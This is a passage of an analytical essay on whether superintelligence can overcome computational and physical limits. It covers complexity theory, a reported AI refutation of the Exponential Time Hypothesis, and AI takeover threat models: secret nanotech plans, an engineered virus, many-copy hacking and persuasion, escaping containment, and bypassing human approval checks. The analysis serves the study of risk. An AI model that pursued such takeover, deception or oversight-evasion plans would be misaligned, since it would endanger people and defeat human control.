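The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, although a capable AI could acquire more. Branwen then examines the general argument that most important tasks are as hard as 3-SAT, so even the best mind can solve only slightly larger problems than people can. According to this argument, solving them brings only slightly larger rewards, which have only small consequences.

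The argument fails at its first step if an agent can accept an approximate answer. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. They have also solved some large cases exactly, including one with 85,900 cities.

Many practical cases are much easier than the worst case. Branwen cites a planning program that solved a 3-SAT puzzle with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. Naam had cited protein folding as an example of a hard problem, and AI later learned to predict the structures of most natural proteins without solving every conceivable case. An agent can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot that sees poorly follows barcodes on the floor.

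Small advantages can also compound. Branwen calculates that a chess program rated 3358 would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. The gap is this wide even though chess is a very hard problem in the sense used in complexity theory.

These replies refute the claim that complexity would make superintelligence unimportant, but they don't show that every hard problem can be bypassed. An approximate key to a coded message is useless, and cryptographers look for problems without easy cases. Branwen answers that spies rarely need to break the mathematics, since they can steal the key or exploit a bug. That is often true, but it depends on somebody having made a mistake.

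### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Branwen also listed the possibility that experts had guessed wrong about an open conjecture as a way past a complexity barrier. This was in the first item of the list, which ran roughly from the least to the most useful in practice.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, explains that researchers cared about the hypothesis because, if it were true, many other problems would be hard as well. For example, checking every group of k people would be close to the fastest way to find k people who all know one another.

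On October 16, 2026, an internal Claude model found an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model wrote 14 million tokens (fragments of text) without human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26, and Anthropic posted its paper the next day. Both algorithms also count all the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. Both companies formalized their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

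P versus NP remained open. The new algorithms take about

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant and the logarithms are to base 2. The exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which is what "2^o(n)" means and why the hypothesis is false. But a fast method in the sense of P versus NP would need an exponent that grew only like log n.

### What the new algorithms make practical

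The exponent shrinks extremely slowly relative to n. The table shows it as a fraction of n, assuming C is 1. This assumption makes the new algorithms look much better than they are.

| Number of variables | Exponent as a fraction of n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1.00 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.66 |
| 2²⁶⁶ (about the number of atoms in the observable universe) | 0.49 |
| 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 0.13 |

The best earlier methods for 3-SAT take about 1.31ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.39n), so the fraction multiplying n in the exponent is 0.39 at every size. Even if C were 1, the new formula would give fewer steps only above about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, and nobody could write down a puzzle that large.

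In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that Anthropic's method starts to beat earlier ones on general 3-SAT at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. Improvements to the method reduced the exponent to 8.6 billion. Majdoddin also calculated that no algorithm built on the same plan could beat earlier ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so better engineering alone will not make the approach useful. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

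The refutation gives faster methods, in the same theoretical sense, for some related problems. One is vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link; it benefits because translating it into 3-SAT adds few variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies problems that the refutation is not known to help, including several whose solution has to form a connected network. The natural way to express that requirement uses about n log n variables, which cancels the gain. Fortnow notes that the algorithms also offer nothing new for finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

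Engineers already solve such puzzles with programs that rely on the easy structure of practical cases. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these programs. Fortnow also asks what a proof that P equals NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that other methods cannot. This supports Branwen's view that worst-case hardness does little to limit what can be achieved in practice.

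### Conjectured and proved limits

Specialists had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis largely because nobody had managed to refute it. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow wrote that researchers lacked the tools to prove strong lower bounds and had to rely on assumptions, which they were unlikely to disprove in the near future. His co-blogger, Bill Gasarch, drafted a similar assessment about two years before the refutation and published it there afterwards, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He cited many people's failed attempts and his own opinion.

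A critic of the premise needs to know what a greater intelligence could find, and failed attempts by people are much weaker evidence about that than about what people can find. Three of Gasarch's favourite conjectures were disproved within about a month. A critic who cites a conjectured limit on computation should therefore allow for a real chance that it is false.

One of the three conjectures was that no method could solve 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n numbers that add up to zero, in substantially fewer than n² steps. Anthropic found a method that takes about n^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, this saves only about 1% of the steps if the two methods are otherwise the same. To save half, the list would need 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers. Gasarch proposed n^1.5 as the next conjectured limit, "at least until AI gives" a slightly better method.

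Researchers also found that a slightly weaker limit could replace the one they had lost. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990. The hypothesis implies that no method for 3-SAT can reduce the exponent from n to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.99. The new algorithms do not contradict it. The paper shows that many of the old hardness results follow from this hypothesis with only slightly smaller exponents. These results are still conditional, because nobody has proved the Satisfiability Hypothesis either.

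The events of October 2026 modestly supported the moderate form of the premise. AI removed a supposed limit that people had failed to remove for 27 years, but this did not make any known practical task easier. A proof that P equals NP might also have no practical use. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps for n variables would be enough for a proof, but with ten variables it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps, while trying every combination takes 1,024.

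Greater intelligence can also make a conjectured limit more certain. In the same month, an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast methods can approximate the answers to hard problems. It follows that, unless P equals NP, no fast method for vertex cover can always find a set within a fixed multiple below two, such as 1.99, of the smallest possible size. Approximation, one of Branwen's ways around complexity, therefore has a worst-case limit, which now depends on one unproved assumption instead of two.

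## What catastrophe arguments need from the premise, 2014 to 2026

Many people who expect superintelligence fear it. They usually argue that AI could kill everyone, or take control from people for good, because somebody will build a superintelligence, its aims will conflict with human survival or freedom, and it will be powerful enough to get its way. The premise that intelligence removes physical and resource limits is part of the last claim. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book lists three questions the book leaves open, including whether an AI with the wrong aims would "actually succeed in overthrowing humanity".

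An argument does not depend on the moderate form of the premise if the catastrophe could still happen with new physical technology arriving no faster than it did in 2026, however clever AI systems become. If the catastrophe could still happen when AI systems also use existing technology no better than capable people do, the argument does not depend on any form of the premise.

### From intelligence to power

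Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made these arguments widely known. He described six abilities that would help an AI gain power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money. In his main takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret and then strikes, perhaps with weapons based on nanotechnology. He defined a fast takeoff as a rise to superintelligence that takes "minutes, hours, or days", as Luuk (2026) recalls in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. But Bostrom also considered slower methods, such as manipulating politics and financial markets or taking over existing weapons. His general case does not depend on the moderate form of the premise, though his most dramatic scenario does.

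The web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked Bostrom's book in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence*, on his website Idle Words. He listed six assumptions behind its argument: thinking minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, much smarter minds are possible, computers can still get much faster, artificial minds would run at the speed of computers, and they would want to improve themselves. Together these lead to a very intelligent machine, but a disaster requires a seventh assumption, about the machine's power over the world.

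Cegłowski also doubted that step. Stephen Hawking's intelligence would not have helped him get an unwilling cat into a carrier, and in 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus that were damaging farms. These examples show that intelligence does not guarantee control. The emu example is less reassuring than it seems, though, because only a handful of soldiers took part and their government soon lost interest. When the authorities offered a bounty in 1934, hunters killed about 57,000 emus in six months.

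In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish more carefully between intelligence and power, the ability to change one's environment. They think power is what matters and that intelligence is only one source of it. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and more knowledge. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* similarly argues that political leaders are powerful because many people accept their authority, not because they can outthink everyone else.

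Intelligence and power are distinct, so great intelligence alone doesn't imply great power. But this doesn't show that power would be hard for an AI to get. An AI could use many of the tools that made people powerful, and people can give it authority, as they do when they let an AI agent spend money or change a company's software. How much more it would need to invent depends on the scenario.

### Sudden death by new technology

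In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any channel to the outside world could easily gain overwhelming power and stop depending on human infrastructure. In his standard example, the AI orders custom proteins over the internet and persuades or bribes someone to mix them. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world, and kill everyone at the same moment. He called this a "lower bound" because he thought a superintelligence would find a method at least as effective.

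This scenario breaks no known law of nature, so it does not need the strong form of the premise. It does need the moderate form, because the AI has to develop a new kind of manufacturing quickly, secretly and with almost no help from human industry. If nanotechnology progressed only at the pace of the Ottawa experiments, the tiny factory would not exist. The phrase "lower bound" is also misleading, because calculations like Drexler's concern what physics permits and set no minimum on how fast anybody could build it. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* criticizes the scenario in more detail by examining the state of mechanosynthesis research.

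Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict the shapes that proteins fold into, and that they asked this less often after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it. He is right that they mistook a current limit for a lasting one. But designing proteins that work together as a factory is much harder than predicting the shape of a natural one. In the laboratory test of Claude's designs, only about 8% of those that passed screening met their target. If a factory needed ten new proteins and each design had an 8% chance of working, the chance that all ten would work on the first attempt would be about one in 90 billion. An AI could do far better by testing the parts separately, since with 28 versions of a part it would have a 90% chance that at least one worked. A superintelligence would presumably also design better proteins and need fewer tests. But unless nearly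 every design worked, it would still need some tests, which take time and might attract attention.

Elsewhere in his argument, Yudkowsky says people could learn to make a superintelligence safe if they had a hundred years and could retry after every failure. He thinks they have to succeed on the "first critical try" because a failure would kill everyone. So he accepts that human reasoning can't replace experiment in a difficult new field, but he expects an AI to build working nanomachines after few experiments or none. These views are consistent because he expects the AI to reason much better than people, but they show how much of his argument depends on the premise. The AI would also face a critical first try, since people who discovered its plan halfway through could shut down its computers.

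The premise also affects his view of what would keep people safe. He thinks somebody would have to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", one that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example, which he does not advocate, is using nanomachines to destroy all the world's graphics chips. He expects several other groups to be able to destroy the world within about two years of the first. If the moderate form of the premise is false, nobody could carry out this act or use nanomachines to destroy the world on that timetable.

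The programmer George Hotz stopped believing in a sudden takeoff after he started a hardware company. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his geohot blog, he complains that suppliers send the wrong part, devices fail after 20 minutes, and cheap shipping from China takes three weeks. His best example is a chip factory, which takes three months to make a chip though people do very little of the work. A faster thinker could not save much time by replacing the people, so it would have to redesign the process, which might be possible but would require new experiments.

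These delays are good evidence against a takeover that requires new hardware within days. Hotz goes further and writes that "you cannot take over the world with tokens", meaning a language model's output. This doesn't follow, because a three-month wait for new chips would not delay an AI that used existing ones.

Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tried to calculate how much intelligence speeds up invention. In Luuk's simulation, an inventor chooses one idea at a time to test. With probability β the inventor picks the best idea available, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are useful, each test has a chance of success of

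β + (1 − β)r.

If 1% of the ideas are useful, a superintelligence with β = 0.9 succeeds in 90.1% of its tests and an ordinary inventor with β = 0.1 succeeds in 10.9%. The superintelligence is therefore about eight times as fast, and it can never be more than nine times as fast, because that is the ratio of the two values of β. When Luuk made each test take 100 times as long, even a perfect inventor needed about 95 times as long to finish.

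This is a clear model of why invention might stay slow, but its assumptions largely determine the result. No inventor in the simulation can find a shorter test, and the maximum speed-up depends on how good people already are. When Luuk compared the superintelligence with an inventor who chose almost at random, it was up to 82 times as fast. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems.

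### A virus, a cure and an army of robots

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a slower story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, their AI releases a highly contagious virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, because people will then turn to it for cures. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that the AI, called Sable in the book, starts by working on a large set of mathematics problems, and that the pandemic comes in several waves. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one possible path rather than a prediction. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their main claim is simply that people will lose control of a superhuman AI by default.

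Sable's plan depends less on the premise than the AI's plan in *AGI Ruin*, because Sable uses people as its workforce until it can do without them. But its virus still has to cause the intended cancers. Cancers usually take years to appear, so nobody could quickly learn from tests whether it did, and designing the virus from theory would require a much better understanding of human biology than anyone had in 2026. This particular virus therefore requires something close to the moderate form of the premise.

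A less elaborate plague would require only the weak form of the premise. Harming people is easier than curing them, since a weapon needs no approval, does not have to be safe, and can cause a disaster even if it fails in most people. Nor is exotic technology necessary, since natural diseases such as the 1918 influenza have killed tens of millions of people.

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In the worse of its two endings, the United States and China race each other and let the AI systems run robot factories, government offices and weapons. The AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. By then they already control the economy and the armed forces because people deployed them. Gaining power this way requires at most the weak form of the premise.

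The date of 2030 also depends on how fast robots can be built. AIs that killed everyone before robots could run power stations and chip factories would soon lose their electricity and spare parts. If there were a million capable robots at the end of 2027, they would have to double every three months to reach a billion by the middle of 2030. At Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about one doubling a year, there would be fewer than six million by then. The AIs could manage with far fewer than a billion robots if they needed to maintain only a small industrial base, but nobody knows how small it could be. Slower growth in the number of robots would delay extinction in this scenario by years, but it might not delay the takeover.

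Kokotajlo's record shows that a forecaster can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about what happens when people use it. In 2021 he wrote a similar forecast of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded.

In his post, Hotz mainly attacks a later scenario, *AI 2040*. He mocks its ocean data centre by asking whether the plan accounts for barnacles, though he also calls such problems manageable. Such problems would affect how much computing power AI systems had by 2040, but 14 years is enough time to build several generations of data centres on land. A takeover by that date would need only the weak form. Hotz also objects that the international consortium the scenario proposes for controlling AI would amount to a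 world government.

### Takeover by ordinary means

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity without superior technology or even superior intelligence, if there were enough of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy that works as well as a person needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the computers that trained the model could run about 300 million copies for a year (about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds). Karnofsky's estimate was similar. The copies could earn or steal money, hire people, break into other computers and win human supporters, and they might cooperate much better than 300 million people would.

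This argument takes account of resource limits. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the copies would need about 32 million H100 chips, which would draw about 22 billion watts. That is two fifths of the average power used by the world's data centres in 2025, but the chips and power stations would already exist because the developer needed them for training. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If training took only 10²⁷ operations, the same computers could run about 300,000 copies. That is comparable to the workforce of a large company rather than the population of a large country, and the copies would have to gain power mainly through allies or theft.

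Karnofsky's argument passes the test without assuming any new physical technology. It also answers the objection that a computer program has no arms or legs. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* notes that a common reply to this objection relies on what it calls "magical" technologies, such as nanotechnology. Stuxnet was a computer worm, discovered in 2010, that damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing their speed. Software can therefore destroy machines by misusing the equipment that already controls them, although Stuxnet's makers needed a great deal of preparation and knowledge of that plant.

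The programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick finds science-fiction scenarios of AI catastrophe unhelpful, but in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) he calls it plausible that AI systems would hack their way out of the computers that contain them, and says this is already happening. In 2026, companies disclosed break-ins by AI systems, which used ordinary hacking methods against existing computer systems.

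Luuk points out that breaking in gives an intruder decisive power only if it can then reach something decisive, such as a weapon or a power grid, and that designers can put slow checks in the way. Adding such checks to the simulation reduced a superintelligence's advantage over an ordinary agent in digital work from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, because both had to wait for the same approvals, and waiting took up most of the time of an agent that made few mistakes.

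The checks help only if the AI cannot get around them. Some people assume that every complex system has a flaw that leads to full control and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk replies that superintelligence does not guarantee such a flaw exists, because that depends on how engineers built the system. This is a good reply about any one system, but an attacker may not care which one it enters. If each of 1,000 important systems had an independent 1% chance of containing such a flaw, the chance that at least one did would be over 99.99%.

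Persuasion is less certain. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a plan that relies on talking generals into surrender would probably fail. But an AI with money could pay people for work that looks harmless and hide its purpose from them.

### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control without any attack. Companies, governments and armies might hand more decisions to AI because it is cheaper, faster or better, until nobody could take the decisions back without causing a collapse. Each step could be legal and even popular. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI ability, and this one does not require a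 superintelligence. Competent, very cheap AI systems might be enough, so the argument does not depend on any form of the premise.

Physical limits might even make such a catastrophe less likely. If robots could not do wiring, nursing and repairs, workers in those jobs would earn a growing share of income as everything else became cheap, and a society that depended on them would have to listen to them. This would protect people's economic power better than their political power. A government that relied on AI for intelligence reports, police work and military planning could lose control of those activities while electricians still earned good wages.

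Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge and a growing share of jobs to involve mainly supervising AI. They also expect AI to spread over decades. This slow pace would give people more chances to correct mistakes, but it is not evidence against a gradual loss of control, which would also be slow.

### What the broader critiques establish

Some critics reject the whole idea of a singularity. Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, does so in *More Everything Forever* (2025). David Wood, a futurist who has written a book on the singularity, attacks Becker in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (2025). According to Wood, Becker calls superintelligence "imaginary" because exponential trends end, scientists do not understand the brain, and no single number measures intelligence. Wood replies that developers train AI systems without copying a brain, and that the end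 of one trend matters only if no other kind of progress is possible. He compares the argument about measurement to chimpanzees taking comfort in the fact that no single number measures the superiority of humans.

Wood makes the stronger case in this exchange, but the exchange is about the forecast, not the premise. He and Becker partly agree on the premise. Wood praises Becker for showing how naive technology leaders are about self-supporting colonies on other planets. The dangers Wood fears do not depend on such colonies.

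*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies arguments such as the objection that intelligence is not a single number. It pretends to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a person. It argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight, volume or any of infinitely many other measures. It also argues that people are already universally large, since they can stand on chairs or on each other's shoulders, and that no machine can be larger than that same machine and a person together. Replacing "large" with "intelligent" turns each argument into a familiar objection to superintelligence. The reasoning must be flawed, because lorries are larger than people.

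The joke works against claims that superintelligence is impossible, but it doesn't support the premise, since a lorry is much larger than a person and still cannot climb a ladder. The argument about people and machines together also has a serious version, which is that the outcome of a conflict depends on whether people have trustworthy AI systems that could help them find and stop a dangerous one.

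In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticized singularitarianism as part of a group of movements they called TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these movements share roots in twentieth-century eugenics and that their vision of the future drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. This history helps explain why people who hope for paradise and people who fear extinction often assume the same almost unlimited machine. But the origins of a belief don't establish whether it is true, and the charge that singularitarianism is a religion has the same weakness. Gebru and Torres also made the stronger argument that engineers cannot properly test a system for safety if it is supposed to do everything, which applies even to AI systems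 with no unusual power over the physical world.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise observe that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its belief in an all-powerful superintelligence. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, compare the imagined machine to an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, which would dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Both papers describe the premise well as it applies to institutions. Kapoor and colleagues are less fair when they cite Amodei's forecast of compressed progress as an example, since Amodei discusses institutions and slow experiments at length.

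Their argument is also stronger for benefits than for dangers, because an AI company has to wait for regulators before it can sell a drug, but an AI acting to cause harm can ignore them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that alignment is only one part of managing the risks, and they call for much more work on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from damage.

The philosopher Dan Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he says that even their best arguments show at most that believers in superintelligence are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. He also notes that believers have often forecast AI abilities better than their critics. In 2022 expert forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.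 This record supports believers' forecasts of AI abilities more than the premise about physical limits, because solving a mathematics problem does not require manufacturing anything. But Williams's main point applies to the arguments about catastrophe. If the sceptics are right about speed, sudden death by nanotechnology becomes much less likely, while the threats that use existing technology remain.

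### What a slower physical world does for safety

The protection that slow physical progress offers depends on what the AI would have to build.

| Threat | Form of the premise it needs | Effect of slow physical progress |
|---|---|---|
| New nanomachines kill everyone at once | moderate | prevents it until somebody can build them |
| A new virus makes people depend on AI | weak or moderate, depending on the virus | allows more time to discover the plan |
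| Robots replace people, and AI then kills them | weak for the takeover, close to moderate for a date of 2030 | keeps AI dependent on human workers for longer |
| AI takes over through hacking, money, persuasion or many copies | weak or none | very little |
| People gradually hand over control | none | may preserve some workers' bargaining power |

Extra time helps because it gives people more chances to notice a secret project. Suppose investigators have a 5% chance of discovering the project each month. Their chance of finding it is about 2.5% if it takes two weeks and 71% if it takes two years. But they also have to be looking and be able to stop what they find.

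The slowness of experiments and manufacturing would not protect people from an AI that gained access to dangerous things that already exist, because it could use them without waiting for either. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, as well as laboratories that store dangerous germs and power grids that people control by computer.

The physical limits that delay an AI when it has to build something can also make an attack worse, because they delay people's response. Software can damage a power grid in minutes, but a large transformer can take two years or more to replace. Vaccines and protective equipment also take time to make.

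People can add delays deliberately. Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring two people with physical keys to approve a dangerous action, so that an AI cannot complete it at the speed of software. Such a barrier would work against a very intelligent system if the system could not bypass it or deceive both people. But operators have to install it before an attack, and Luuk warns that companies have a commercial reason to remove approval steps, which slow ordinary work.
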